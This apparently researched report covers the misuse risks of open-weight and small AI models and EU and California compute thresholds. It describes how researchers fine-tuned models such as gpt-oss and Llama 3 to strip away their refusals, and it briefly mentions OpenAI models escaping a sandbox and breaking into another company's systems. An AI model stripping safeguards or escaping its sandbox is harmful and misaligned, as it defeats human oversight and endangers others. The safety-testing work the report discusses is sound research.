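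Attackers don't yet seem to have benefited much. Lbath and colleagues found that the number of publicly recorded flaws more than doubled in 2026. But for flaws that attackers exploited soon after disclosure, the typical delay before the US government listed an attack has stayed at two to five days since 2022. Defenders may be keeping up, or the records may miss some attacks.

### Small models trained to find flaws

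Specialised training seems to help small models with the narrower parts of this work. *VulnLLM-R* (2025) describes a small model trained to reason about whether code is faulty. The model beat leading commercial models on that task, and as part of a larger system it found 15 previously unknown flaws in five popular projects. The system also relied on a conventional program-analysis tool to gather the surrounding code for the model.

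*Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues, 2026) compared six leading general models with a specialised one that runs on a single graphics chip. The specialised model wrongly flagged 9.7 per cent of sound functions, compared with between 10 and 50 per cent for the general models. Of the functions it flagged, 90.4 per cent were flagged correctly.

That last figure depends on how common flaws are. Together, the two percentages imply that nearly half or more of the functions in the test were faulty. In the imaginary program with 10 flaws among 10,000 functions, the same model would raise about 970 false alarms, and at most about 1 per cent of its warnings would be right. It would still be much better than a model that flags half of all functions.

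Training can also help models prove that a suspected flaw is real, which filters out false alarms. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof-of-Vulnerability Generation with Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes a system built mainly on open models fine-tuned for this job. The system did substantially worse when the researchers substituted general-purpose models. It found five previously unreported flaws, three of them memory leaks, though it still relied on the general-purpose GLM-5.2 to pick out the relevant code.

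Refusal training wouldn't do much to stop attackers from using these specialised models, because finding or confirming flaws is their entire purpose.

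## Publishing model weights, with gpt-oss as the case

Refusal training protects a general-purpose model against misuse mainly while its developer controls the weights. Once the weights are published, anyone who downloads them can train the refusals away, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

Suppose two open-weight models have equal knowledge of viruses, but one refuses 99 per cent of harmful requests and the other refuses half. The difference matters for a curious teenager, who will probably use the model as downloaded, but hardly matters for a determined attacker, who can remove the refusals. The worst harms would probably come from determined attackers, so the main question before publishing a model is what it could do without its refusals, and tests of default behaviour don't measure this dangerous capability.

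### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of its two gpt-oss models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company asked two questions before the release:

- Could an attacker fine-tune the larger model to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry, or in hacking?
- Would publishing it significantly advance what open models can do in biology?

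In biology, OpenAI counts a model as High if it gives novices enough extra help to create a known biological threat.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI acted as the attacker. Earlier release tests had mostly measured how often the published version of a model refused. The OpenAI researchers instead assumed an attacker with technical skill, good training data and millions of dollars for computing, but without the means to build an equally good model from scratch.

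The researchers first rewarded gpt-oss-120b for answering harmful requests. Afterwards it refused almost none of them and kept its general abilities. They then trained one version for biology and another for hacking. The biology version learned to search the web while working and practised on expert problems, such as finding deliberate errors in laboratory instructions. The hacking version practised on 264 puzzles from security competitions.

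The researchers compared the biology version with three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with a version of OpenAI's closed o3 that doesn't refuse. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High.

| Biology test | Compared with o3 | Compared with the open models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical know-how, multiple choice | One point better | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
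| Written answers on the stages of creating a biological threat | Worse | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Significantly better |

The published model scored zero on the written answers because it always refused. With refusals removed, the biology version beat the human experts' score of about 20 per cent. A test of the published model's default behaviour would therefore have found no cause for concern. The biology version still fell short of experts at finding errors in protocols.

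OpenAI also ran four tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks. On average, the biology version did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. These results are a little less reassuring than those from OpenAI's own tests, where o3 was nearly always ahead. SecureBio and the evaluation group METR gave feedback on the study.

The hacking training achieved very little. Scores on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, by less than the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. No model, including o3, completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints. The original gpt-oss never refused these tasks, so removing refusals couldn't help. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon.

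An attacker could also keep trying. Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. That many attempts might be acceptable to someone searching downloaded code for flaws, but would be a serious problem for someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live network.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached High in either area, even after this training. OpenAI also found that, on most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model scored about as well as gpt-oss-120b. These findings contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

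### How far to trust the result

The finding about existing open models holds for the published version of gpt-oss without web browsing, but the specially trained version was generally the best open model in the biology tests. However, OpenAI had not given the other models the same training. An attacker would choose whichever model was most dangerous after retraining, so the ideal comparison would retrain them all. The researchers say they lacked the capacity to do that and therefore underestimated what the other models could do.

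They may also have underestimated what an attacker could do with gpt-oss. Their training data was fairly small, their tools were simple, and they didn't try further pretraining on the biology that OpenAI had filtered out. A real attacker might find a better method years after release, when OpenAI could no longer withdraw the model.

OpenAI's filter, which roughly halved the text from several biology datasets, seems to have made little difference. When the researchers removed the refusals from o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without this filter, it did no better on biology than gpt-oss. But O'Brien and colleagues tested near-complete removal, a much stronger measure, so this isn't good evidence against thorough filtering.

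Even so, this test was much more informative than those other developers had published. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) found no sign in public documents that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their open models with the safeguards removed.

### The safety gap in Llama 3

Dombrowski and colleagues, at the research organisation FAR.AI, ran a simpler version of this test on models of many sizes. They fine-tuned Llama 3 models on just 51 harmful requests with helpful answers, then measured two things before and after:

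- accuracy on the public multiple-choice test of hazardous biology that O'Brien and colleagues also used
- compliance, the share of 283 harmful questions about biological weapons that the model answered.

They multiplied the two to estimate how much dangerous help a model would give. The safety gap is the stripped model's score minus the original model's.

| Llama 3 model | Accuracy, original | Compliance, original | Compliance, stripped | Score, original | Score, stripped | Safety gap |
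|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 57% | 2% | 58% | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| 3 billion | 66% | 3% | 70% | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| 8 billion | 73% | 0% | 73% | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 70 billion | 82% | 18% | 78% | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| 405 billion | 85% | 3% | 80% | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.65 |

As released, the smallest and largest models looked almost equally safe, answering 2 and 3 per cent of the harmful questions. Once both were stripped, the largest scored twice as high as the smallest. The gap between released and stripped scores dips at 70 billion parameters only because that model already answered 18 per cent of the questions as released.

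The scores are a rough guide to the effect of size. They probably overstate the danger of the smallest model, because a model can score 46 per cent on this test without knowing any biology. The smallest model scored 11 points above that and the largest 39. On the other hand, the fine-tuning removed refusals less completely from the smallest models, which accounts for part of the rise in the stripped models' scores with size.

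A different way of disabling refusals, which edits the weights without training, made the 8-billion-parameter model comply 98 per cent of the time. That gives it a combined score of 0.73, higher than the 405-billion-parameter model's 0.68. The comparison isn't fair, because Dombrowski and colleagues couldn't get this method to work well on the largest model. But it suggests that accuracy is a better guide to the effect of size than the combined score.

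A narrow gap doesn't mean that a model is safe, either, so the score after fine-tuning matters more than the gap when deciding whether to publish weights. The smallest Qwen2.5 model, with 0.5 billion parameters, answered 74 per cent of the harmful questions as released, so it had few safeguards to remove. Fine-tuning lowered its score from 0.38 to 0.23, but raised the 72-billion-parameter model's score from 0.18 to 0.77.

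People can also remove safeguards by accident. After Dombrowski and colleagues fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama on 50 examples with safe answers, its compliance rose from 0 to 74 per cent. A company could do this while adapting a model to its own work, then publish the model without realising that its safeguards had weakened.

The study covers only two model families, and someone who can answer multiple-choice questions about viruses may be unable to grow one. Still, the study supports the idea that larger models can do more harm, and shows that measuring refusals can completely hide the difference.

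### How soon small models catch up

A small model is generally less dangerous to publish than a large one from the same period. But small models improve quickly, so a size limit would protect less each year.

Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that a single gaming chip costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the world's best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, a DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters scored 61 per cent on a test of difficult science questions in May 2025. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored 60 per cent seven months earlier, and GPT-4 had scored 31 per cent in 2023. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular tests, so the real delay may be somewhat longer.

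More recent estimates mostly cover open models of any size, many of them far too large to run on a gaming chip. Epoch AI put the best open models an average of four months behind the best closed ones between January and May 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the delay in hacking at six to seven months as of October. Import AI (2026) reports that the AI Security Institute's earlier estimate was four to seven months, down from 6–10 months through most of 2025.

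The estimated lag of open models depends heavily on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* found that they were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can't easily train for a test they haven't seen, so the longer lag is probably the better estimate for unfamiliar work.

The best open models' abilities will take longer to reach home computers. Osman (2026), in *The Desktop Frontier*, predicts that a model running on one gaming chip will match GLM-5.2, a leading open model of mid-2026, in about 18 months. GLM-5.2 was some months behind the closed models, so home computers would trail the closed models by nearly two years. This is one engineer's forecast, but it suggests that Epoch AI's estimate of 6 to 12 months may be too short for the long coding and hacking tasks that matter most now.

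### Ability per parameter

The "densing law" describes the same trend in terms of parameters. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, define a model's capability density as

density = effective parameters / actual parameters

A model's effective parameter count is the number of parameters a standard reference model would need to get the same test scores. If a 2-billion-parameter model does as well as a 6-billion-parameter reference model, its density is 3.

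Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"* reports that the highest density among open models doubled about every 3.5 months. That figure comes from the version of the study published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025, which covers 51 models. It amounts to roughly an elevenfold increase a year, close to the tenfold fall in size that Puri found. If the trend held for every ability, a model of about 11 billion parameters could match gpt-oss-120b after a year, and one of about 1 billion could match it after two.

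There are good reasons to doubt that it will hold so widely. The law is based on the best model at each date and on well-known tests, which developers can train for. It also assumes that the reference model trains on a fixed 1 trillion tokens, so a developer who trains a small model on far more text raises its density by using more compute. Developers have been doing this, and Epoch AI finds that training data per active parameter in open models has tripled each year since 2022. Measured by training compute, progress is slower but still fast. Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls about sixfold each year.

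Factual knowledge doesn't seem to follow the densing law. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. A tenfold increase in parameters raised accuracy on factual questions by about 15 percentage points. Newer models were no better than older ones of the same size, although the law predicted a gain of about 15 points a year. Small models have become much better at reasoning, but they apparently can't store many more facts.

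This could make small size protect against misuse for longer in biology, where obscure facts matter a great deal, than in hacking. But a model with web access can look facts up. OpenAI trained its biology version to browse the web, and Wallace and colleagues attribute most of that version's improvement to browsing and the removal of refusals. Small size therefore protects best when misuse depends on facts that are hard to find online.

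### What distillation contributes

Distillation can speed up this catch-up, because it requires a large model's answers but not its weights. DeepSeek used its large R1 model to train a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, which scored 62 per cent on the science questions in Epoch AI's data. Qwen2.5, Alibaba's ordinary chat model of the same size, had scored 47 per cent.

Distillation doesn't fully explain the improvement in small models, because Alibaba's own reasoning model of the same size scored 59 per cent. Xiao and colleagues found that the distillation and pruning methods common in 2024 usually produced models with a lower density than the originals. Better data and longer training must account for much of the improvement.

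Still, keeping a large model's weights private doesn't fully contain its abilities, because of distillation. A company can at least watch for customers who collect answers in bulk, and close their accounts. If the weights are public, anyone can generate as many answers as they can afford, without refusals. So publishing a large model's weights also makes future small models more capable.

### When a developer should publish

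The simplest rule would restrict the publication of large models and let developers publish small ones freely. It would be predictable and easy to apply, and the Llama results give it some support. But the size limit would have to be revised often, perhaps every year, and the rule would not restrict small models trained for a dangerous task.

A rule based on the tested worst case would deal with both problems. A developer would strip the model's safeguards and retrain it, as OpenAI did, and publish it only if it stayed below a fixed level of danger. But this test is expensive, and a university group with an 8-billion-parameter model lacks OpenAI's large budget and advanced training methods. FAR.AI's free toolkit can strip and test models of up to about 300 billion parameters using eight data-centre chips. A reasonable compromise would be to screen models with a similar tool first and require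 the expensive test only for those with worrying scores.

Another approach is to judge a model by how much it adds to the danger from those already public. If an equally capable model is available, withholding a new one achieves little. This reasoning works for a single release but makes a bad general rule, because it lets the least careful developer set the standard for everyone else and allows small increases in risk to add up. If each new model scores three points higher on a test of dangerous capabilities than the best public one, every release looks harmless, but after ten of them the best public model scores 30 points higher. Wallace and colleagues warn about this buildup and say that developers should consider absolute risk too.

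OpenAI considered both absolute risk and added risk, and in 2025 both favoured release. That may change, because a new model could exceed the High threshold and still add little to what attackers can already download. Withholding it would bring only a small benefit, but a fixed limit does little to constrain developers if they can exceed it whenever someone else has. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models may reach High if progress continues at a similar pace. They call for better ways to prevent harmful retraining and for stronger public defences against biological and cyber attacks.

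Others would rather leave the decision to developers, because openness has large benefits. Dombrowski and colleagues, despite their findings, say that open models bring huge gains in innovation, privacy and personalisation. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patient records to another company. Researchers also need open weights to study how safeguards fail, and couldn't do most of the experiments on retraining without them. These benefits are strongest for models that are well below dangerous levels, which includes most small ones, so they are compatible with a worst-case test for the rest.

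### The releases of 2026

The argument became more urgent in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3. Interconnects AI, a newsletter on open models, judged that K3 had cut the lag behind the best closed models to perhaps three to five months, from six to nine. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's products so profitable. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at about $1,000 each, before users received the fixes.

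Moonshot had a commercial reason to publish the model's weights. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that demand for K3 exceeded the company's computing capacity within three days, and that publishing the weights would let other companies run it. The article also quotes Dean Ball, an OpenAI official, who argued that a world dominated by open models could lead to "full AI communism". Yet OpenAI and Google signed a letter supporting open models, while Anthropic declined to sign, according to Caixin's *开闭源之争再起* (2026). The founder of the chipmaker Nvidia led the letter.

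Neither China nor the United States had settled on a policy that summer. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Xi Jinping called for both openness and "security and controllability" in a July speech, and argues that China has not decided how to balance them. Shen (2026) reports in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* that some analysts expected tighter Chinese rules soon. In the United States, K3 set off a debate about banning Chinese open models (Feng, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*). A ban could stop American companies from building products on K3, but it would do little about attackers, who have no reason to obey it and can download the weights elsewhere.

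## The European Union's 10^25 threshold and its exceptions

The European Union's AI Act already places duties on the developers of the largest models, whether or not they publish the weights. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025) describes the law as regulating general-purpose models by capability. The Act uses training compute as a first estimate of capability. Developers can dispute the result, and the European Commission, which enforces these rules, can add smaller models or move the threshold.

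### How the Act sorts models

The rules cover only general-purpose models, meaning those that can competently do a wide range of tasks. A recital, an explanatory note at the front of the law, suggests including models with at least a billion parameters that were trained on a large amount of data. The European Commission's guidelines convert this into a compute threshold, so a model should normally count as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text, speech, or images or video from text. Developers use roughly that much compute to train a billion-parameter model on a large amount of data.

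The 10^23 FLOP threshold for general-purpose models is only a guide, and a model's capabilities take priority. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, but an unusually versatile model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP is.

The next step is to identify models with "systemic risk", which are general-purpose models with high-impact capabilities. The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The table applies both steps to some examples. The first three come from the guidelines, and the status of the others is inferred from their compute, not ruled on by the Commission.

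| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Likely status |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, 3.8 billion parameters | 7.5 × 10^22 | Probably not general-purpose |
| Language model, 600 million parameters | 1.3 × 10^23 | General-purpose |
| Model that only transcribes speech | 10^24 | Not general-purpose |
| Evo 2, 40 billion parameters | 2.2 × 10^24 | Probably not general-purpose |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.7 × 10^24 | General-purpose |
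| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10^24 in pre-training | General-purpose, close to the line |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Presumed to have systemic risk |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro is so close to the 10^25 threshold that another 3 per cent of compute would take it over. The total includes compute used for fine-tuning and most other work that improves a model before release. Developers' estimates may also be off by up to 30 per cent.

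Evo 2 took more compute than Qwen3-8B, but it generates DNA, not language. The systemic-risk rules therefore probably can't apply to it, no matter which viruses its developers include in the training data. They also can't apply to a small model trained only to find software flaws. The Act's first step excludes many of the models that are dangerous because of specialised training.

### What the developer then has to do

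Every developer of a general-purpose model has to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The Act waives the documentation requirement if the developer publishes the weights under a free and open-source licence and doesn't charge for the model, but this exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk.

Developers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate the models, test them against attacks, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft, according to Insurance Journal (2025). They must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching 10^25 FLOP or of learning that it will. Companies plan their compute in advance, so they often have to notify the Commission before training starts.

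Someone who fine-tunes another company's model takes on these duties only if the fine-tuning significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rough test is whether the fine-tuning used more than a third of the original training compute, which for Llama 3.1 405B would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Dombrowski and colleagues removed most of that model's refusals with a tiny fraction of that amount, so their fine-tuning would fall below this threshold.

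### Why good behaviour is not a defence

A developer whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that the model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risk. Under the Commission's guidelines, a strong safety record does not help this argument. Safeguards that the developer has added or plans to add are not grounds for an exemption, because the model still poses risks that somebody has to keep assessing and reducing. The developer can present those safeguards later, as part of meeting its duties.

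To get an exception, a developer needs to argue that its model is not among the most advanced. It should submit test scores, or forecasts of them if training isn't finished, and the Commission strongly advises adding details such as the parameter count and how the developer selected the data. The Commission also considers how far the model exceeds the threshold, so a developer at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP has an easier case than one at 10^26.

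Ignoring safeguards at this stage seems right. The threshold is about what a model could do, and regulators can only know that refusal training or a guard works if someone keeps testing it.

Data filtering is a harder case, because it removes knowledge and not just willingness. Suppose a developer filters hazardous biology out of a leading model's training data so thoroughly that the model knows no more virology than a small one. The risk of biological misuse would be lower, but the model would still match its rivals in programming and most other subjects. It would probably still be classified as having systemic risk, since the comparison is with the most advanced models in general. The guidelines include no example of this.

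The developer bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. If the Commission accepts the argument, the duties end at that point, but the developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

The level of ability that counts as "most advanced" rises as models improve, so a new model with the abilities of a leading 2024 model could have a good case for exemption in 2026, even though it could do just as much harm as the older model.

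### Bringing in models below the threshold

The Commission can also designate a general-purpose model with less compute, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's panel of scientific experts. It has to conclude that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Annex XIII of the Act lists what it should consider:

- the number of parameters
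- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute, or stand-ins for it such as cost and energy use
- the kinds of input and output, with biological sequences given as an example
- test results, including how autonomous the model is and which tools it can use
- its reach among businesses, with a high impact presumed at 10,000 registered business users in the EU
- the number of registered end users.

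Designation is the Act's main way of covering a small model that is unusually capable, perhaps because its developer distilled it from a much larger one. It is less clear whether designation could also cover a small model with modest abilities and an enormous number of users. Röttger and colleagues' concern about bias applies to such models. Annex XIII lists reach among the criteria, and the Act allows designation for equivalent impact. But the Act defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, so a developer could argue that popularity alone isn't enough.

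The mention of biological sequences would help the Commission designate a chatbot that could also design proteins, but it doesn't help with Evo 2, because the Commission can designate only general-purpose models.

The developer of a designated model takes on the extra duties when the Commission informs it of the decision. After six months, the developer can ask for a reassessment, but only for reasons that have arisen since the designation.

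### The rule for "similarly safe or safer" models

The third exception reduces the work required for a model classified as having systemic risk, if the developer can show that it is no more dangerous than one the developer has already assessed. The model keeps its classification. The exception is part of a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which companies can sign and follow as one way to comply with the Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant text.

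The developer first needs a "safe reference model", which has to meet three conditions:

1. The model was on the market before the Code's publication, or it has been through a full risk assessment that found its risks acceptable, and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, has received the report.
2. The developer knows enough about the model's design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes this for a company's own models.
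3. There is no other good reason to think that the model's risks are unacceptable.

The new model must then meet three conditions of its own:

1. The developer doesn't foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on quick tests of general ability and of abilities relevant to that harm. The developer may disregard minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
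3. There are no known differences in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that would materially raise the risk, and no other reason to think that it is higher.

The developer has to leave a margin for uncertainty and apply the conditions to each risk separately, so a model might meet them for harmful manipulation but not for large-scale hacking. The Code names four risks that every signatory must consider: weapons of mass destruction, large-scale hacking, harmful manipulation and loss of human control.

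Unlike in a challenge to the classification, a model's behaviour matters here, but it can't make up for greater ability. A new model that scores clearly higher than the reference model on biology tests fails the second condition, even if it refuses more requests.

That condition can be hard to meet. In Anthropic's tests, Haiku 4.5 was mostly weaker than the older Sonnet 4 at biology and hacking but did better on one virology task. A developer with those results who wanted to use Sonnet 4 as the reference would have to argue that the better virology result didn't matter.

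The Code reduces four duties for a model that qualifies:

| Usual duty | For a similarly safe or safer model |
|---|---|
| Have independent outsiders evaluate the model | Not required for that risk |
| Give outside researchers free access after release, including to a version with few safeguards | Not required for that risk |
| Update the report to the AI Office every six months, for a company's most capable models | Not required if the model qualifies for every risk |
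| Publish a summary of the report where needed to manage risk | Not required |

The developer must still run its own evaluations, write a report that justifies using the rule, monitor the model after release and report serious incidents. If the reference model turns out not to be safe, the developer has six months to find another one or do all the work it skipped.

Companies that release several sizes of model at once benefit most. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by FAR.AI, gives the example of a developer that trains an Opus, a Sonnet and a Haiku together. According to the talk, if the developer shows that Opus is safe and gives the other two similar safeguards, it has very little left to do for them. This slightly understates the remaining duties, but the developer can cover several models in one report when it makes sense to assess them together.

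A newcomer has no model of its own to use as a reference. It could try to use another company's, but it would have to know that model well, and downloading the weights wouldn't reveal everything about the training. The Code does let small companies write less detailed reports.

The rule's main weakness is that it waives outside testing on the basis of tests the developer runs itself. A company can overlook the same problem in both models, or choose tests too easy to reveal a difference. A reference model that was on the market before July 2025 may never have had a full assessment. The conditions also don't prevent a model that qualified under the rule from becoming the next reference model, so minor increases could add up.

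A separate exemption frees a developer from the Code's security measures against theft if its model is less capable than at least one open-weight model. Guarding a model closely makes little sense when anyone can download a better one. But the best open models are now only months behind the best closed ones, so this exemption could soon cover any closed model that is not fairly new.

### A distilled model, worked through

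Suppose a company has fully assessed a model with 400 billion parameters. It then trains a 30-billion-parameter model from scratch on 40 trillion tokens, 5 trillion of them generated by the large model. The company has to work out whether the small model's training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

| Work | Calculation | FLOP | Counts towards the small model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the small model | 6 × 30 billion × 40 trillion | 7.2 × 10^24 | Yes |
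| Writing 5 trillion tokens with the large model | 2 × 400 billion × 5 trillion | 4.0 × 10^24 | Yes, if the text stays private |
| Training the large model on 15 trillion tokens | 6 × 400 billion × 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | No |

The total is 1.12 × 10^25, so the Act presumes that the small model has systemic risk. If the company had generated more text and discarded it, the compute used to generate that text would count too.

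Publishing the 5 trillion tokens would reduce the total to 7.2 × 10^24, below the threshold, without changing the model. The Commission excludes the compute used to generate public synthetic text because such text may be impossible to tell apart from other public data. That is a good reason when someone else generated the text, but a company knows which text its own model generated.

If the company had instead started from some of the large model's weights, the compute used to train those weights would count, and the small model would be far above the threshold.

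Now suppose that the company keeps the text private and wants to use the rule for similarly safe models. These are its invented test scores, out of 100:

| Test | Large model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| General ability | 80 | 71 |
| Weapons of mass destruction | 60 | 47 |
| Hacking | 45 | 49 |
| Manipulation | 55 | 50 |
| Evading human control | 40 | 33 |

The small model does better at hacking because the company gave it extra training in programming. If the two models have similar safeguards and tendencies, the small model probably qualifies for the other three risks. For hacking, the company must either show that four points make no material difference or pay for an outside evaluation. Under the Code, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations, so qualifying can save a company about a month of testing.

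The answer could change if the company had offered the large model only through its own servers but published the small model's weights. Attackers could then remove the small model's refusals and run it without supervision. That is a materially different way to cause harm, so the small model would probably fail the first condition even if it scored lower on every test.

Most small models don't need this rule because they fall well below 10^25 FLOP, so their developers have no systemic-risk duties to reduce. However, the Commission treats everything a company develops from one large pre-training run as the same model, and it notes that distillation makes the boundaries hard to draw. A small model with its own pre-training run seems to count as a separate model, but a lighter version of a large model may not, in which case it would share the large model's classification whatever its size.

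### The dispute over an outdated threshold

When the EU adopted the threshold, few companies could reach it. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), "a handful" of companies were developing models with systemic risk. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that the duties would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, they warned that the threshold might soon cover far more than the most advanced models, citing estimates of hundreds of models within a few years.

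In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so. The Act, as reproduced on the law firm Hannes Snellman's website, requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk. A complete list would give a firmer number than this forecast.

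The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, which doesn't require a new law. According to a recital quoted by Mishcon de Reya, another law firm, it should adjust the figure as algorithms improve and hardware becomes more efficient, and add tests of capability.

But better algorithms don't clearly justify a higher threshold. A threshold meant to cover only the leading models should rise as their developers use more compute. If the aim is to cover every model that could help someone cause a disaster, the threshold should fall, because developers need less compute each year to reach the same ability. Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of six each year. At that rate, a developer could match a two-year-old 10^25 FLOP model with about 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which is not far above the threshold for counting as a general-purpose model.

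The Act mostly follows the first aim, since it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. The Code's drafters wanted the Commission to state clearly that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier. That would let a small office concentrate on the newest dangers. But a model that can help make a biological weapon is still dangerous after a better one appears, and by then smaller models that anyone can download may have the same ability.

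The Commission could also reduce the load without raising the threshold, by deciding challenges to its classification quickly, as the drafters proposed. The rule for similarly safe models should also help, because many of the additional models will probably come from companies that already have an assessed model. It does much less for a company that crosses the threshold for the first time.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

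The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 but did not change the threshold. The amending law, in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), does not change the articles on classifying models with systemic risk or on their developers' duties. The consolidated version in the European Commission's *Article 51* still gives the figure as 10^25. The law firm Steptoe notes that the amendments did not suspend or delay the duties for general-purpose models. The delays mainly apply to the rules for high-risk uses of AI.

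From 2 December 2026, one of the Act's new provisions bans AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems built for that purpose and systems that foreseeably produce such images and lack adequate safeguards. It would cover a small program like DeepNude, which no sensible compute threshold could reach. A ban like this works when lawmakers can name the harmful use in advance and the tool has little legitimate use. A ban on models that find software flaws would be much harder to write, because defenders need the same tool.

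### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

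According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), developers of the most advanced models must address risks from hacking, manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. This includes Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, even though its training compute was nearly four times the threshold.

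Uuk (2026) reported in October, in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, that the Commission faced criticism within the EU over how quickly it was enforcing the Act and how much it was spending on the work. In 2025 the Code's drafters had already called for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff. By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

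## California's 10^26 threshold and the dispute over lowering it

California's main AI safety law also covers models based on their training compute. Its threshold is 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's. In late 2026, Anthropic proposed that rules for large developers start at 10^25 instead. Two events that year are relevant to the proposal. In July, OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems, and California's law did not require OpenAI to report it. In December, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used less than 10^26 FLOP.

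### From a presidential order to a state law

The figure of 10^26 comes from the executive order on AI that President Biden signed in October 2023. The order defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one that:

- learns from broad data, mostly without human labels
- has "at least tens of billions of parameters"
- works across a wide range of contexts
- performs well at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health, or could easily be modified to do so.

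Adding safeguards against those uses did not exempt a model from the definition. An 8-billion-parameter model was too small to meet it, however dangerous its training had made it.

A company can't check the last condition until it has a model to test. The order therefore directed the Commerce Department to write a technical definition. Until then, the reporting rules would apply to any general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations to train. No publicly known model had used that much, so at first the rules would cover only the next generation of models.

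Before President Trump revoked the order, California's legislators had already used its 10^26 threshold in the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, a 2024 bill by state senator Scott Wiener. The bill covered models that exceeded the threshold and cost more than $100 million to train, as well as some fine-tuned versions if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In his veto message, which KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* quotes, Newsom wrote that focusing only on the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security". He also warned that smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous.

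A year later Newsom signed a narrower bill by Wiener that used the same threshold. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The law sets no minimum parameter count. A foundation model must be trained on broad data, produce general output and adapt to many tasks, so a DNA model such as Evo 2 probably falls outside the law regardless of its training compute.

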